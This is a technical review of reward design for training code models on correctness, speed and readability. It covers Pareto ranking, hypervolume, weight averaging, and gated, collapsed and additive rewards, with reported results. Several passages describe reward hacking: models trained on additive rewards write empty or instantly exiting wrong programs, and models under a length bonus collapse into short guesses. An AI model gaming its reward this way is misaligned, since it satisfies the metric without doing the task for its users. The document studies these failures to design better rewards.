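### Verma's failed runs

Verma tried separate normalisation on his 4-billion-parameter search agent and got no improvement in any of four versions. He calls his method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from Nvidia's GDPO, although both normalise each score within the group before combining them. The first version treated the five parts of his original reward as separate scores.

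| Version | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five scores normalised separately | Failed |
| G2 | Scores for the agent's search strategy | Unstable, then crashed |
| G3 | Strategy scores gated | Ran out of memory around step 213, having learned nothing |
| G4 | A limited budget for secondary rewards | Learned nothing by about step 250 |

Verma blames correlations between the scores. An agent that searches more may answer better, but it also costs more, so the advantages for correctness and cost can cancel out. Correctness dominated the original sum, but normalising each score separately removes that dominance unless the weights restore it. Ichihara and colleagues' formula implies that correctness would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the total advantage even if five equally weighted scores were unrelated. Verma concludes that secondary scores should depend on correctness instead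 of being normalised alongside it.

This explanation is plausible, but the runs don't test it well. Verma didn't measure the best results of the first two versions, and a memory failure ended the third. The baseline these versions failed to beat combined a gated reward with Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps the model from settling too early on a narrow set of answers. Verma limits his conclusion to search tasks with correlated scores and says that separate normalisation may work where the scores are unrelated.

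## What can Pareto-based selection do that a single score cannot?

Pareto-based selection doesn't require fixing the tradeoff between speed and readability before training, as weighted sums, gates and lexicographic orderings do. It ranks one program above another only if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and it keeps every program that no other outranks. It can therefore keep program E, which is neither the fastest nor the most readable and which no weighted sum of the two scores would choose, but without a further rule it also keeps the empty function.

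### Dominance and fronts

Among the correct programs, B is faster than E but less readable, and E is faster than A but less readable, so none of the three dominates another. Suppose the model also writes program F, which has nested loops and one-letter names and scores 0.2 on efficiency and 0.3 on readability. A is just as fast as F and more readable, so A dominates F. B and E also dominate F.

The Pareto front is the set of programs that no other program dominates, here A, B and E. Non-dominated sorting gives these programs rank 0, sets them aside, and gives rank 1 to the front of the remaining programs, which is F.

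NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, sorts its candidates this way. It repeatedly alters a population of solutions and keeps the better ones. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to find network designs that are accurate and use little energy. The search draws two designs at random and makes the one with the lower (better) rank a parent. To choose between solutions in the same front, NSGA-II uses crowding distance, which *Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025) defines through the gap between a solution's nearest neighbours on each score. NSGA-II favours solutions with larger gaps, which spreads the population along the front.

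A Pareto front contains several programs only if the scores conflict. *EffiPair* (2026) presents a method for speeding up model-written code. It doesn't optimise for readability, and it reports that the rewritten code can be more compact and harder to understand.

### Why no weights choose E

If efficiency has weight w and readability has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.9 − 0.7w, B scores 0.3 + 0.6w, and E always scores 0.5. A beats E when w is below 0.57, and B beats E when w is above 0.33, so at least one of them beats E at every weight. E comes closest to the top score at w = 0.46, where A and B both score 0.58.

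On a plot of efficiency against readability, E lies below the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can only select points that a rubber band stretched around the whole set would touch, so it misses any part of the front that curves inwards. With an efficiency of 0.5, E would need a readability above about 0.64 for some weighting to select it. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports 100 runs with weighted sums on a test problem whose front curved inwards, and they found only solutions at the extremes.

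Other single scores can choose E. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev score, the largest weighted distance from an ideal point, so lower is better. If the ideal is 1 on both scores and the weights are equal, A's largest shortfall is 0.8, B's is 0.7 and E's is 0.5, so the Chebyshev score selects E. The bucketed ordering described earlier also chose E. In the small environments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), Chebyshev scores found more of the inward-curving part of the front than weighted sums did, but still missed some solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated options during training, found most of the front.

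The limit on weighted sums largely disappears if the designer cares only about a policy's average scores. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.55 on efficiency and 0.6 on readability, which beats always writing E on both. Random mixtures fill in the inward curves. This fits a proposition in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) that solving the weighted problem for every possible set of weights finds all the Pareto-optimal policies. But a user receives a single program, which under this mixture is either slow or hard to read. E is worth keeping only if each program must be acceptable on both scores.

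### The empty function on the front

If we add the wrong programs C and D and treat strict correctness as a third score, D joins A, B and E on the front. D is the empty function, which scores 1 on both efficiency and readability, so only a correct program with the same perfect scores could dominate it. C has rank 1 because D dominates it. If we use the pass rate instead of strict correctness, C scores higher than D on correctness and joins the front too. All five programs then have rank 0, so the sorting doesn't favor any of them.

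Dominance has no weights, so it can't make correctness count for more than efficiency or readability, as a weighted sum can. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes the same problem in a search that minimises a model's error and its size, where a tiny model with a large error tends to survive for many generations.

*Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2022) reports this in a search for formulas that fit a dataset, which optimized for accuracy and small size. In 30 runs of NSGA-II, each with a population of 500 formulas, small formulas first spread through most of the population. Averaged across runs, formulas of size one, the smallest possible, made up more than 30% of the population throughout.

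The usual fix is to treat correctness as a constraint. Under rules proposed by Kalyanmoy Deb, any solution that meets the constraints beats any that doesn't. If two solutions both meet them, Pareto dominance decides, and if neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins. When the constraint is passing every test, solutions that fail rank below all those that pass, in order of pass rate. A, B and E therefore come first, followed by C, which fails one test in ten, and then D.

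The rule can protect correctness better than the hard gate did when it is combined with ranks. Suppose the three levels earn 2, 1 and 0. The nested loops of program A always earn 2. A lookup table that works 90% of the time and otherwise contains C's mistake earns 1.9 on average, which is less than the nested loops earn. Under the hard gate with λ = 1, the lookup table earned more on average at the same success rate. The protection disappears if the working lookup table is also at least as readable as the nested loops, because it then dominates them and earns more.

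### Ranks as rewards

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the five programs average 1.4, so A, B and E each have an advantage of +0.6, C has −0.4 and D has −1.4. *POCA* (2026), which trains models to draw images containing text, uses a similar signal in GRPO. Images on the best front get positive advantages, those on the worst front get negative ones, and the rest get zero.

Among correct programs, this signal rewards speed or readability only when one program is at least as good as another on both. If the two scores are unrelated and never tie, this happens in half of all pairs, and a group of 16 correct programs has about 3.4 on its front on average. With a third unrelated score, one program is at least as good as the other on all three in only a quarter of pairs, and the average front grows to about 6.5 programs. If the scores conflict, as they do for A, B and E, every correct program may be on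 the front, in which case speed and readability have no effect on the update.

Pareto ranking can also determine which outputs get a bonus. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write short sets of unit tests. It counts how many deliberately broken versions of a program each set catches, and gives a brevity bonus only to sets that no other set dominates on broken versions caught and number of tests. By this rule alone, an empty set would qualify, because no set can have fewer tests.

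### Hypervolume contribution

Hypervolume measures how much of the score space a group of programs covers. With two scores, each program covers the rectangle between the origin and its own point. A, B and E together cover an area of 0.45. Each program on the front has a hypervolume contribution, which is the area that would be lost if it were removed. B contributes 0.12, A 0.08 and E 0.06. A second copy of B would add no area. D, a wrong program, covers the whole square by itself, so if wrong programs counted, no correct program would contribute anything.

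In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) apply this measure only to circuits that pass their tests. Their models write code that describes digital circuits. A circuit that fails earns 0, and one that passes earns 1 plus its hypervolume contribution, capped at 3. The three scores are the power use, delay and area of a reference circuit, each divided by the new circuit's value for the same quantity. The prompt lists the circuits found so far with their measurements, and the model writes the next one.

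Suppose the first circuit only matches the reference. It adds a volume of 1 and earns a reward of 2. Repeating it adds no volume and earns 1. A new design that would add 0.2 earns 1.2 if it works, so it needs more than an 83% chance of working to have a higher expected reward than repeating the first circuit.

Takeshita and colleagues trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 45 problems. The table shows the volume covered after ten rounds, as a share of the volume covered by the best circuits from all methods combined.

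| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 19.1% | 38.4% |
| Tests and a single quality score, no circuit history | 18.0% | 37.8% |
| Tests only, with history | 19.2% | 33.5% |
| Tests and a single quality score, with history | 21.6% | 32.0% |
| Tests and hypervolume contribution, with history | 32.4% | 43.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison. Both versions trained on the same 78 problems. The single quality score is the product of the three ratios, which equals the hypervolume contribution of a first circuit apart from the cap, so the two rewards differ mainly in whether they subtract what earlier circuits already cover. Subtracting it added about 11 percentage points for both models. The 7B model's first circuit was no better with the subtraction (26.7% against 27.7%), so the gain came entirely from later circuits. The version trained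 with the single score often wrote the same circuit again.

The method therefore helps a designer who wants several options. It gives less reason to expect a better program from a single attempt.

### Training on dominance comparisons

Pareto comparisons can also replace the reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) treats every test as a separate objective. Suppose that, out of three tests, program A passes the first two, program B passes only the third, and program C passes only the first. A dominates C, but B is not comparable with either. A pass-rate reward would rank B below A and level with C.

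Their method, POLPO, gives each program a score based on how much more likely the current model is to write it than a reference model:

s = β log(π(program)/π_ref(program))

Here π and π_ref are the two models' probabilities, and β sets the scale. The scores determine a probability for every complete ranking of the group. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all the rankings that agree with the dominance comparisons, and training increases the total. In the example, three of the six possible rankings agree, and their total probability is

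e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₃))

where s₁ belongs to the program with two passes and s₃ to the one it dominates. The incomparable program drops out, so the update takes no position on it.

Yamashita and colleagues first used a toy task in which a small policy fills in the branches of a program that must give the right output for 60 numbers. In all 15 runs, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program, after about 100,000 samples or fewer on average. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward never reached that level within 512,000 samples, and GRPO with a pass-rate reward reached it in seven runs. In one version of the task, the policy trained with the pass-rate reward passed 98% of the tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling the number 33, which needed a special case.

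The gains were smaller with language models. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model passed every test. The MBPP figures are averages of three runs, and the APPS figures come from a single run.

| Training | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 |
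| DPO on dominance pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 |

Yamashita and colleagues conclude that POLPO's improvement depends on both dominance comparisons and its way of fitting them jointly. DPO on pairs in which one program dominates the other did worse than both versions of GRPO in every column of the results table. A version of GRPO with advantages based on dominance also failed to beat them on MBPP.

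Tests are also an easier case than speed and readability. One program can pass every test, so the best solution involves no trade-off between tests. Any program that passes at least one test also dominates an empty function that fails them all. There may be no program that is both the fastest and the most readable. POLPO also gets no training signal from a group in which no program dominates another, and such groups would be common if speed and readability conflict.

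### Search without changing the model

Most uses of Pareto selection for code are in evolutionary search, where a language model proposes programs and the system chooses which ones to show it in the next prompt, without changing the model's weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. According to Takeshita and colleagues, its developers found that keeping programs that do well on different criteria can lead to more varied proposals, even when the user cares about only one criterion.

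Research on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, often uses methods other than Pareto-based selection. *KernelFoundry* (2026) sorts kernels by how they use memory and divide work, which keeps its archive varied without comparing kernels on several scores. *K-Search* (2026) uses a single score, which is 100 times the speedup over the best existing kernel if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

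Few studies use Pareto selection to train a code model. A survey by Masud and colleagues found none. Takeshita and colleagues and Yamashita and colleagues have published newer work, but neither group trains a model on both the speed and the readability of ordinary software. *CorrGRPO* reports a better Pareto front for correctness and efficiency, but uses the front only to compare finished models.

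### Keeping a set of models

A designer who keeps several models can also wait until after training to choose between speed and other qualities. Training a model for every set of reward weights takes a lot of compute. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead trained one model per reward from the same starting point, then averaged the models' parameters in different proportions. With two models, a parameter that is 0.10 in one and 0.12 in the other becomes 0.11 in an equal mixture. The user can choose the proportions without more training.

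In summarization with a 7-billion-parameter model, mixtures of two trained models formed a Pareto front close to the one from many separate training runs with weighted rewards. Chambon and colleagues found that a model trained on speed alone may write no correct programs, so this method doesn't transfer directly to code.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) instead varied how much the reward depended on speed. Five models earned 1 for passing every test with an input shorter than a given limit, and 0 otherwise. The limits were 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 characters, and a sixth model had to pass every test. A slow program can pass the small tests but runs out of time on the large ones, so the strictest version is a collapsed reward that scores correctness and speed together.

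Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one. They used the larger model in three settings: reasoning alone, using a Python tool, and working in a terminal. All the models in a comparison started from the same weights, trained on the same problems, and were then evaluated with the full LiveCodeBench tests.

Stricter training changed how programs failed but hardly changed how many problems the models solved. The following figures are averages over three runs of the 32B model without tools. After training on inputs of up to 1,000 characters, 17.3% of its programs for hard problems ran out of time or memory, and 37.5% gave a wrong answer or crashed. After training on all the tests, which are exactly the kind used in the evaluation, the figures were 8.7% and 49.0%. The model solved 61.7% of all LiveCodeBench problems after the first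 kind of training and 61.6% after the second.

For example, one problem asks where a set of falling bars comes to rest. The model trained on small inputs ended up simulating the fall step by step and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on all the tests began with a more complex data structure and gave wrong answers in all five.

The trade-off appeared on problems near the limit of a model's ability, which were hard problems for the 32B model but already medium ones for the 7B model. It remained after Zheng and colleagues relabelled some of the failures. Some programs that run out of time also contain bugs, so the team reran the timed-out programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge those still unresolved. This moved 5 to 32% of the resource-limit failures into the other category.

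They then combined the weights of a loosely trained and a strictly trained model:

θ = (1 − α)θ_loose + α·θ_strict

Values of α between 0 and 1 mix the loose and strict models, and these mixtures reproduced the trade-off of the separately trained models. Values above 1 extrapolate past the strict model, and values below 0 extrapolate past the loose one. For example, with α = 2, a weight that is 0.10 in the loose model and 0.12 in the strict one becomes 0.14. Going past the strict model further reduced resource-limit failures but increased wrong answers. For the 32B model with the Python tool, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. At more extreme values the share fell, mostly because the model ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

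Extrapolation also made correct programs faster. On 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, programs from the model with α = 2 ran 1.14 times as fast on average as those from the strict model, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the speedup was 1.30. These comparisons leave out problems that only one model solved, and α = 2 lies outside the range where the solve rate stayed flat, so the faster model may solve fewer problems.

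The reward that gives partial credit for passing tests up to a larger size is the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards, and the model trained on it fell on the same trade-off curve. Feng and colleagues found a similar curve when they varied the DPO data. As they raised the share of pairs that compare speed from 0 to 90%, programs became faster but less often correct. With only speed pairs, speed and correctness both got worse.

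A set of models can also solve more problems than any one of them. The models solved 47% of the hard problems at some values of α but not at others. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 hard problems at least once, mixtures between the two trained models together solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised the total to 88. Benefiting from this variety requires running several models and picking out the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues also chose five models using one set of problems and tested them on newer ones. The five models beat the best single model only when they could generate and submit enough programs.

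## Which scheme worked best when several were trained on the same problems?

Rewards that give credit for speed only when the program is correct worked best. Chambon and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with each of six kinds of reward. In their best setting, the collapsed and two-gate rewards roughly doubled the share of programs that were both correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions, with no clear loss of correctness. An additive reward with equal weights also led to faster programs, but far fewer were correct.

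### How the experiment worked

The problems came from programming contests. Each had one set of tests for correctness and another, with larger inputs, for speed. Contest problems suit this kind of training because many people have submitted solutions, and a new solution's speed can be scored against theirs. Chambon and colleagues trained on 1,000 problems and tested on another 302. The rewards covered correctness and speed but not readability.

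The researchers first trained Qwen 2.5 7B on examples of worked reasoning, after removing the contest problems from them. Each main run then updated the model 10,000 times, which took about 30 passes over the training problems. To test a trained model, they had it write 20 programs for each problem. The p100 score is the percentage of programs that are correct, however slow. The p50 score is the percentage that are correct and also among the fastest half of human solutions. The p30 and p10 scores are defined the same way, but for the fastest 30% and 10%.

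Every run used the same version of GRPO, adapted to noisy timings. Besides leaving out the division by the standard deviation, it scales each program's contribution by a fixed length of 32,768 tokens, because using the program's own length would penalise long wrong answers too weakly. It also discards programs that the model wrote more than 30 updates earlier, because the speed of the test machines may have changed since then. Larger batches raised p100 by 10 to 25% and p30 by up to 60% in relative terms.

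### The six rewards

In the formulas below, c is +1 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one, instead of the 1 and 0 used so far. Similarly, g is +1 for a fast program and −1 for a slow one.

| Reward | Formula | Wrong, slow | Wrong, fast | Correct, slow | Correct, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | c | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed only | g | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Additive | (c + g)/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
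| Two-gate | (1 + c)(1 + g)/4 − (1 − c)/2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapsed | (1 + c)(1 + g)/2 − 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Multitask | c on half the tasks, g on the other half | – | – | – | – |

Chambon and colleagues judged whether a program was fast in two ways. In the ranking setting, a program counted as fast if its average rank among human solutions on the speed tests was in the top 30%. In the time-limit setting, they kept only the speed tests that human solutions finished in under two seconds on average, and a program counted as fast if it finished at least 90% of those tests within half a second.

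Suppose that an efficiency of at least 0.5 counts as fast for the five example programs. B and E then earn 1 under the additive, two-gate and collapsed rewards. The slow but correct program A earns 0 under the additive and two-gate rewards and −1 under the collapsed reward. The wrong programs C and D earn 0 under the additive reward and −1 under the other two. Only the two-gate reward separates A from the empty function D, but the additive and collapsed rewards still had very different effects in training.

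### The results

The table shows the results for the 7B model. The two correctness-only runs don't depend on the speed setting.

| Reward | p100, ranking | p50, ranking | p30, ranking | p10, ranking | p100, time limit | p30, time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 | – | – |
| Correctness only, improved tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 | – | – |
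| Collapsed | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 |
| Two-gate | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 45.7 | 14.9 |
| Additive | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 39.1 | 13.7 |
| Multitask | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 38.0 | 12.5 |
| Speed only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because the other rewards also use the improved tests, which include extra correctness tests as well as speed tests. The improved tests raised correctness by 3.4 points but p30 by only 1.6, so most of the speed increase under the gated rewards came from the rewards themselves.

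Based on repeated runs with the same settings, two single runs must differ by more than about 2.0 points at p100 or 1.6 points at p30 to rule out chance with 95% confidence. In the ranking setting, the collapsed and two-gate rewards are too close to separate on either score. The additive reward's loss of correctness is far too large to be due to chance.

The gated rewards also used a stricter definition of correctness than the additive one. They gave no credit to a program that printed a wrong answer on a speed test, but a program that only ran out of time could still earn credit. This stricter definition probably explains little of the gap, because a correctness-only run that used the extra correctness tests but no speed tests still reached 46.7% at p100.

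### Why the additive reward lost correctness

The additive reward never ranks a wrong program above a correct one, since a fast wrong program only ties with a slow correct one. But like other weighted sums, it can make giving up worthwhile. If the model's attempts at a problem are correct with probability p and fast with probability f, their average reward is

p + f − 1

An empty function earns 0, so attempts that are fast 60% of the time must be correct more than 40% of the time to score higher. A model that solves fewer than half of its problems will face many such cases. Chambon and colleagues also attribute the loss to the credit that fast but wrong programs receive.

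Of the programs that were still correct after additive training, 42% (15.1/35.8) ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. The figure was 41% for the collapsed reward, 37% for the two-gate reward and 20% for correctness-only training on the improved tests. These shares are only a rough guide because the models solved different problems, but they suggest that the additive reward's weakness was in correctness, not speed.

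A larger correctness weight might have helped, but the published sweep gives results only for equal weights. The paper also defines a version with two thirds of the weight on correctness, under which an attempt gets a higher reward than an empty function if 2p + f is greater than 1. If 60% of attempts are fast (f = 0.6), more than 20% must work (p > 0.2), compared with more than 40% under equal weights.

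Multitask training has a similar weakness. Because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, alternating between c and g pushes the model in the same average direction as adding them, if the prompts are the same. But each update covers only about three problems, so some updates may reward speed alone, and the model wrote no correct programs when speed was the whole reward. With the fast-or-slow signal, multitask training led to lower correctness than the additive reward. With a ten-level speed score, the two were almost equal in the ranking setting, at 39.8% and 39.5%.

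### Why the collapsed reward did well

The collapsed reward looks risky. It doesn't limit how much correctness a model can give up for efficiency or readability, and 40 to 50% of groups had no learning signal at the start of one run with this kind of reward.

Over whole runs, however, the collapsed reward left only slightly more batches without a signal. Correctness-only training on the original tests skipped 25% of batches for this reason. Adding the speed tests raised this to about 28%, and using the collapsed reward raised it to about 32%. Enough programs were both correct and fast for the model to keep learning. The model could earn the reward only by writing correct code, so the reward still taught correctness.

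The collapsed reward also rewards speed more. A correct program that becomes fast gains 2 points under the collapsed reward but only 1 under the two-gate reward, and this difference carries over to the update because GRPO doesn't rescale it here. This fits the time-limit results, where p30 was 2.5 points higher with the collapsed reward.

The comparison may favour the collapsed reward, though, because Chambon and colleagues chose the ranking and time-limit settings after a wider search in which most runs used that reward. Other settings might have suited the two-gate reward better.

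The gains hold even when speed is measured differently from how the reward measured it. When Chambon and colleagues evaluated the models under 60 combinations of tests, time limits and rankings, the model trained with the top-30% threshold was within one point of the best on 52 of them. Training time was also within 5% of that for correctness-only training on the same tests.

### Smaller values of λ

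The two-gate reward also had a continuous version, in which a correct program's reward rose steadily with its speed. A wrong program earned −1 and the fastest correct program earned 1. The slowest correct program earned 0, 1/3 or 1/2, in variants the paper calls 50/50, 66/33 and 75/25 respectively.

These are hard gates with different values of λ. If the slowest correct program earns ℓ, it earns 1 + ℓ more than a wrong one, and speed can add another 1 − ℓ. Therefore

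λ = (1 − ℓ)/(1 + ℓ)

| Split | Rewards for correct programs | λ | Largest relative loss of correctness that can pay | p100 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 47.6 | 12.7 |
| 66/33 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/2 | 33% | 47.1 | 10.7 |
| 75/25 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 | 25% | 46.4 | 10.4 |

Lowering λ didn't raise correctness. The model was already about as correct with λ = 1 as after correctness-only training, so there was no loss of correctness for a tighter limit to prevent. Lowering λ did reduce the speed gain, and p30 fell most of the way back to the baseline of 9.3%.

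With λ = 1, the continuous reward reached a p30 of 12.7%, compared with 17.8% for the two-gate reward with a fast-or-slow threshold. Chambon and colleagues think coarser rewards filter out some timing noise. The threshold may also help by concentrating the reward on improvements that matter for p30. A correct program that moves from an average position of 40% to 25% gains 1 point under the threshold but only 0.15 under the continuous reward.

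A version with ten levels of speed could help separate these explanations, but the paper reports two different results for it. In the reward sweep, its p30 is 15.5%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 13.8% for the same setting and 15.5% for a different way of ranking. If 13.8% is right, any advantage of ten levels over the continuous reward could be due to chance, which would leave little support for the noise explanation.

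### Rewarding raw running time

Chambon and colleagues also tried a simpler reward based on the average number of seconds a program took per test. With correctness counted as 1 or 0, the linear version is

R = correctness + (1 − seconds/10) − 1

This hardly changed the results on the original tests. Those tests take 0.088 seconds on average, so a typical program scores about 0.99 for speed whether or not it is well optimised. The trained model reached 44.9% at p100 and 8.3% at p30.

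The longer speed tests gave a stronger signal but lowered correctness. The linear version reached 43.1% at p100 and 10.9% at p30, and a version based on the logarithm of the time reached 42.5% and 11.1%. Compared with correctness-only training on the same tests, they raised p30 by less than two points and lowered correctness by about four.

When the reward uses raw seconds, a program that takes 0.1 seconds gets the same credit whether human solutions take 0.05 seconds or 5. The formula also gives a very fast wrong program almost 0 instead of −1, although the paper's main text describes the reward as going only to correct programs.

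### When a gate still lost correctness

Some ways of deciding which programs were fast made the collapsed reward fail. In one, Chambon and colleagues set a separate time limit for each test at a chosen percentile of the human times on that test. They stopped these runs after 5,000 updates because too many groups gave no learning signal. At that point, the models' p100 scores were between 31.0% and 35.5%, while runs in the ranking and time-limit settings had reached 40.9% and 42.9%.

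A program may be unable to meet all these limits at once, because the best times on different tests may come from different human solutions. One solution may be fastest on long lists and another on lists with many repeated values. Correct programs would then often miss the limits and earn as little reward as wrong ones.

Another design first picked the best human solutions overall, then set each test's limit to the slowest time among them. When Chambon and colleagues used the best 20% of solutions, p100 fell to 39.2% and p30 was 16.4%. With the best 80%, which gives looser limits, p100 was 45.0% and p30 was 17.7%. The stricter limits reduced correctness without making more programs fast. A two-gate reward might have worked better with strict limits, because it still rewards slow but correct programs, but this comparison didn't include one.

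### Larger models

Chambon and colleagues repeated some of the runs with Qwen 2.5 32B and with CWM 32B, a code model from Meta. Each cell below gives p100 and then p30.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 / 7.7 | 54.8 / 9.4 | 69.8 / 13.7 |
| Correctness only, improved tests | 46.9 / 9.3 | 60.0 / 14.2 | 71.5 / 17.1 |
| Collapsed, ranking | 46.2 / 19.1 | 55.7 / 24.2 | 70.2 / 30.9 |
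| Collapsed, time limit | 46.9 / 17.4 | 48.2 / 19.2 | 70.5 / 30.1 |
| Two-gate with ten levels, ranking | 46.5 / 13.8 | 59.6 / 21.8 | 70.1 / 28.0 |
| Additive, ranking | 35.8 / 15.1 | not run | 68.3 / 31.0 |

Training Qwen 2.5 32B with the collapsed reward did reduce correctness. Chambon and colleagues report a small improvement in the ranking setting, but their comparison is with training on the original tests. p100 was lower than with correctness-only training on the improved tests, by 4.3 points in the ranking setting and 11.8 in the time-limit setting. With the two-gate reward, p100 was only 0.4 points lower, and p30 still reached 21.8%. Chambon and colleagues don't estimate the variation between runs for this model, but an 11.8-point drop is much larger than the variation they found for the other two models.

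Correctness-only training did not make this model's code faster. On the original tests, p100 rose from 49.2% after 1,000 updates to 54.8% after 10,000, while p50 fell from 22.2% to 21.1%. With the collapsed reward, p50 rose from 23.4% to 39.6% over the same period.

For CWM 32B, the additive reward did almost as well as the collapsed reward: its p30 was the same and its p100 was 1.9 points lower. One likely reason is that the model solves about 70% of the problems, so p + f is greater than 1 on most of them and giving up rarely earns a higher reward. The sweep on this model left out the multitask, speed-only and continuous rewards.

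The models also attempted the LiveCodeBench problems with no time limits, so slow programs were not penalized. Correctness-only training on the original tests gave the best results. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 52.7% of the problems after this training, compared with 52.4% after training with the two-gate reward with ten levels and 49.1% with the collapsed reward with ranking. For CWM 32B, the figures were 56.4%, 53.8% and 53.9%, in the same order.

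Chambon and colleagues also compared speed on this set, using each model's median correct program for each problem. The model trained with the collapsed reward had a faster program than the correctness-only model in 82.9% of comparisons for CWM 32B and 72.9% for Qwen 2.5 32B. But correctness-only training on the improved tests had already reached 69.3% and 72.5%, so better tests explain nearly all of the advantage for Qwen.

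### Other comparisons of gated and additive rewards

In the comparison described earlier, Fan and colleagues also got better results from gating reasoning scores than from adding them. Jing and colleagues didn't test an additive reward, but their running-time reward sped up programs by only 1.1% on EffiBench-X, compared with 3.9% for RLPF.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 3,741 programming problems and tested them on 185 others. A program counted as fast if it took less than 60 milliseconds on its slowest test. The additive reward was the average of a correctness score and a speed score, each 0 or 1. The gated reward was 0 for a wrong program, 0.5 for a slow correct one and 1 for a fast correct one, which is a two-gate reward with λ = 1.

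In the table, "solved" is the percentage of problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct. "Fast" is the percentage of all programs that were correct and faster than a human reference solution.

| Training | 1.7B, solved | 1.7B, fast | 4B, solved | 4B, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 5.9 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| Correctness only | 32.5 | 10.3 | 59.3 | 16.4 |
| Additive | 9.6 | 4.3 | 35.0 | 20.1 |
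| Additive, no division by standard deviation | 13.2 | 6.6 | 39.1 | 16.3 |
| Scores normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 14.8 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 20.8 |
| Gated | 35.5 | 9.9 | 59.5 | 21.5 |

All three versions that added the scores solved fewer problems than the untrained models. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation didn't prevent this, because the two scores already had equal weights. As in the experiment by Chambon and colleagues, the additive reward could still make the remaining correct programs fast. The larger model wrote almost as many fast correct programs with this reward as with the gate, but solved far fewer problems. For the smaller model, the gate preserved correctness but didn't increase the share of fast correct programs.

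Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified model of training. In it, one kind of program always earns the speed score, another earns the correctness score with probability ρ, and no program earns both. The additive reward averages 0.5 for the fast programs and 0.5ρ for the attempts at correctness. Training settles on the fast programs whenever ρ is below 1, even if the model starts out more likely to attempt the problem.

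In an extreme test, they counted a program as fast only if it finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. After additive training, 98.4% of the smaller model's programs exited within that time, and the model solved none of the problems. With the gate, it solved 33.5% of them.

The code experiments didn't include a collapsed reward, but Li and colleagues tried one on mathematics problems, and it failed. A model earned 1 only if its answer was correct and its whole response was shorter than 200 tokens. Both models learned to write about nine tokens, just enough to guess a number. With four attempts per problem, the smaller model solved 14.2% and the larger one 21.9%. When trained with a two-gate reward and the same length limit, they solved 45.3% and 58.1%. They also gave more answers that were both correct and short, even though the collapsed reward was given only for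 those.

The difference between the two tasks may explain why a collapsed reward worked for contest code. In the mathematics experiment, reasoning counted towards the length limit, so the easiest way to meet it was to stop reasoning, whereas a program's running time doesn't depend on how long the model thought before writing it. A guessed program is also much less likely to pass every test than a guessed number is to be right.

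Li and colleagues also tried an additive reward with 90% of the weight on correctness, again in mathematics. Both models still collapsed into short guesses with the length bonus. The other bonus was for negative answers, which are rarely correct. With it, the larger model solved 61.6% of problems, compared with 63.4% after correctness-only training, but the smaller one solved only 4.0%. These runs divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify the effect of a small weight, so the same weights might be safer in the version of GRPO that Chambon and colleagues used.

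## What happens when a readability score is added?

In the published experiments, training usually improves whatever readability measure the reward contains. The effect on correctness varies, and there is much less evidence that people find the resulting code easier to read. One difficulty is that an automatic readability score is only a proxy for a developer's judgment.

### What the automatic scores miss

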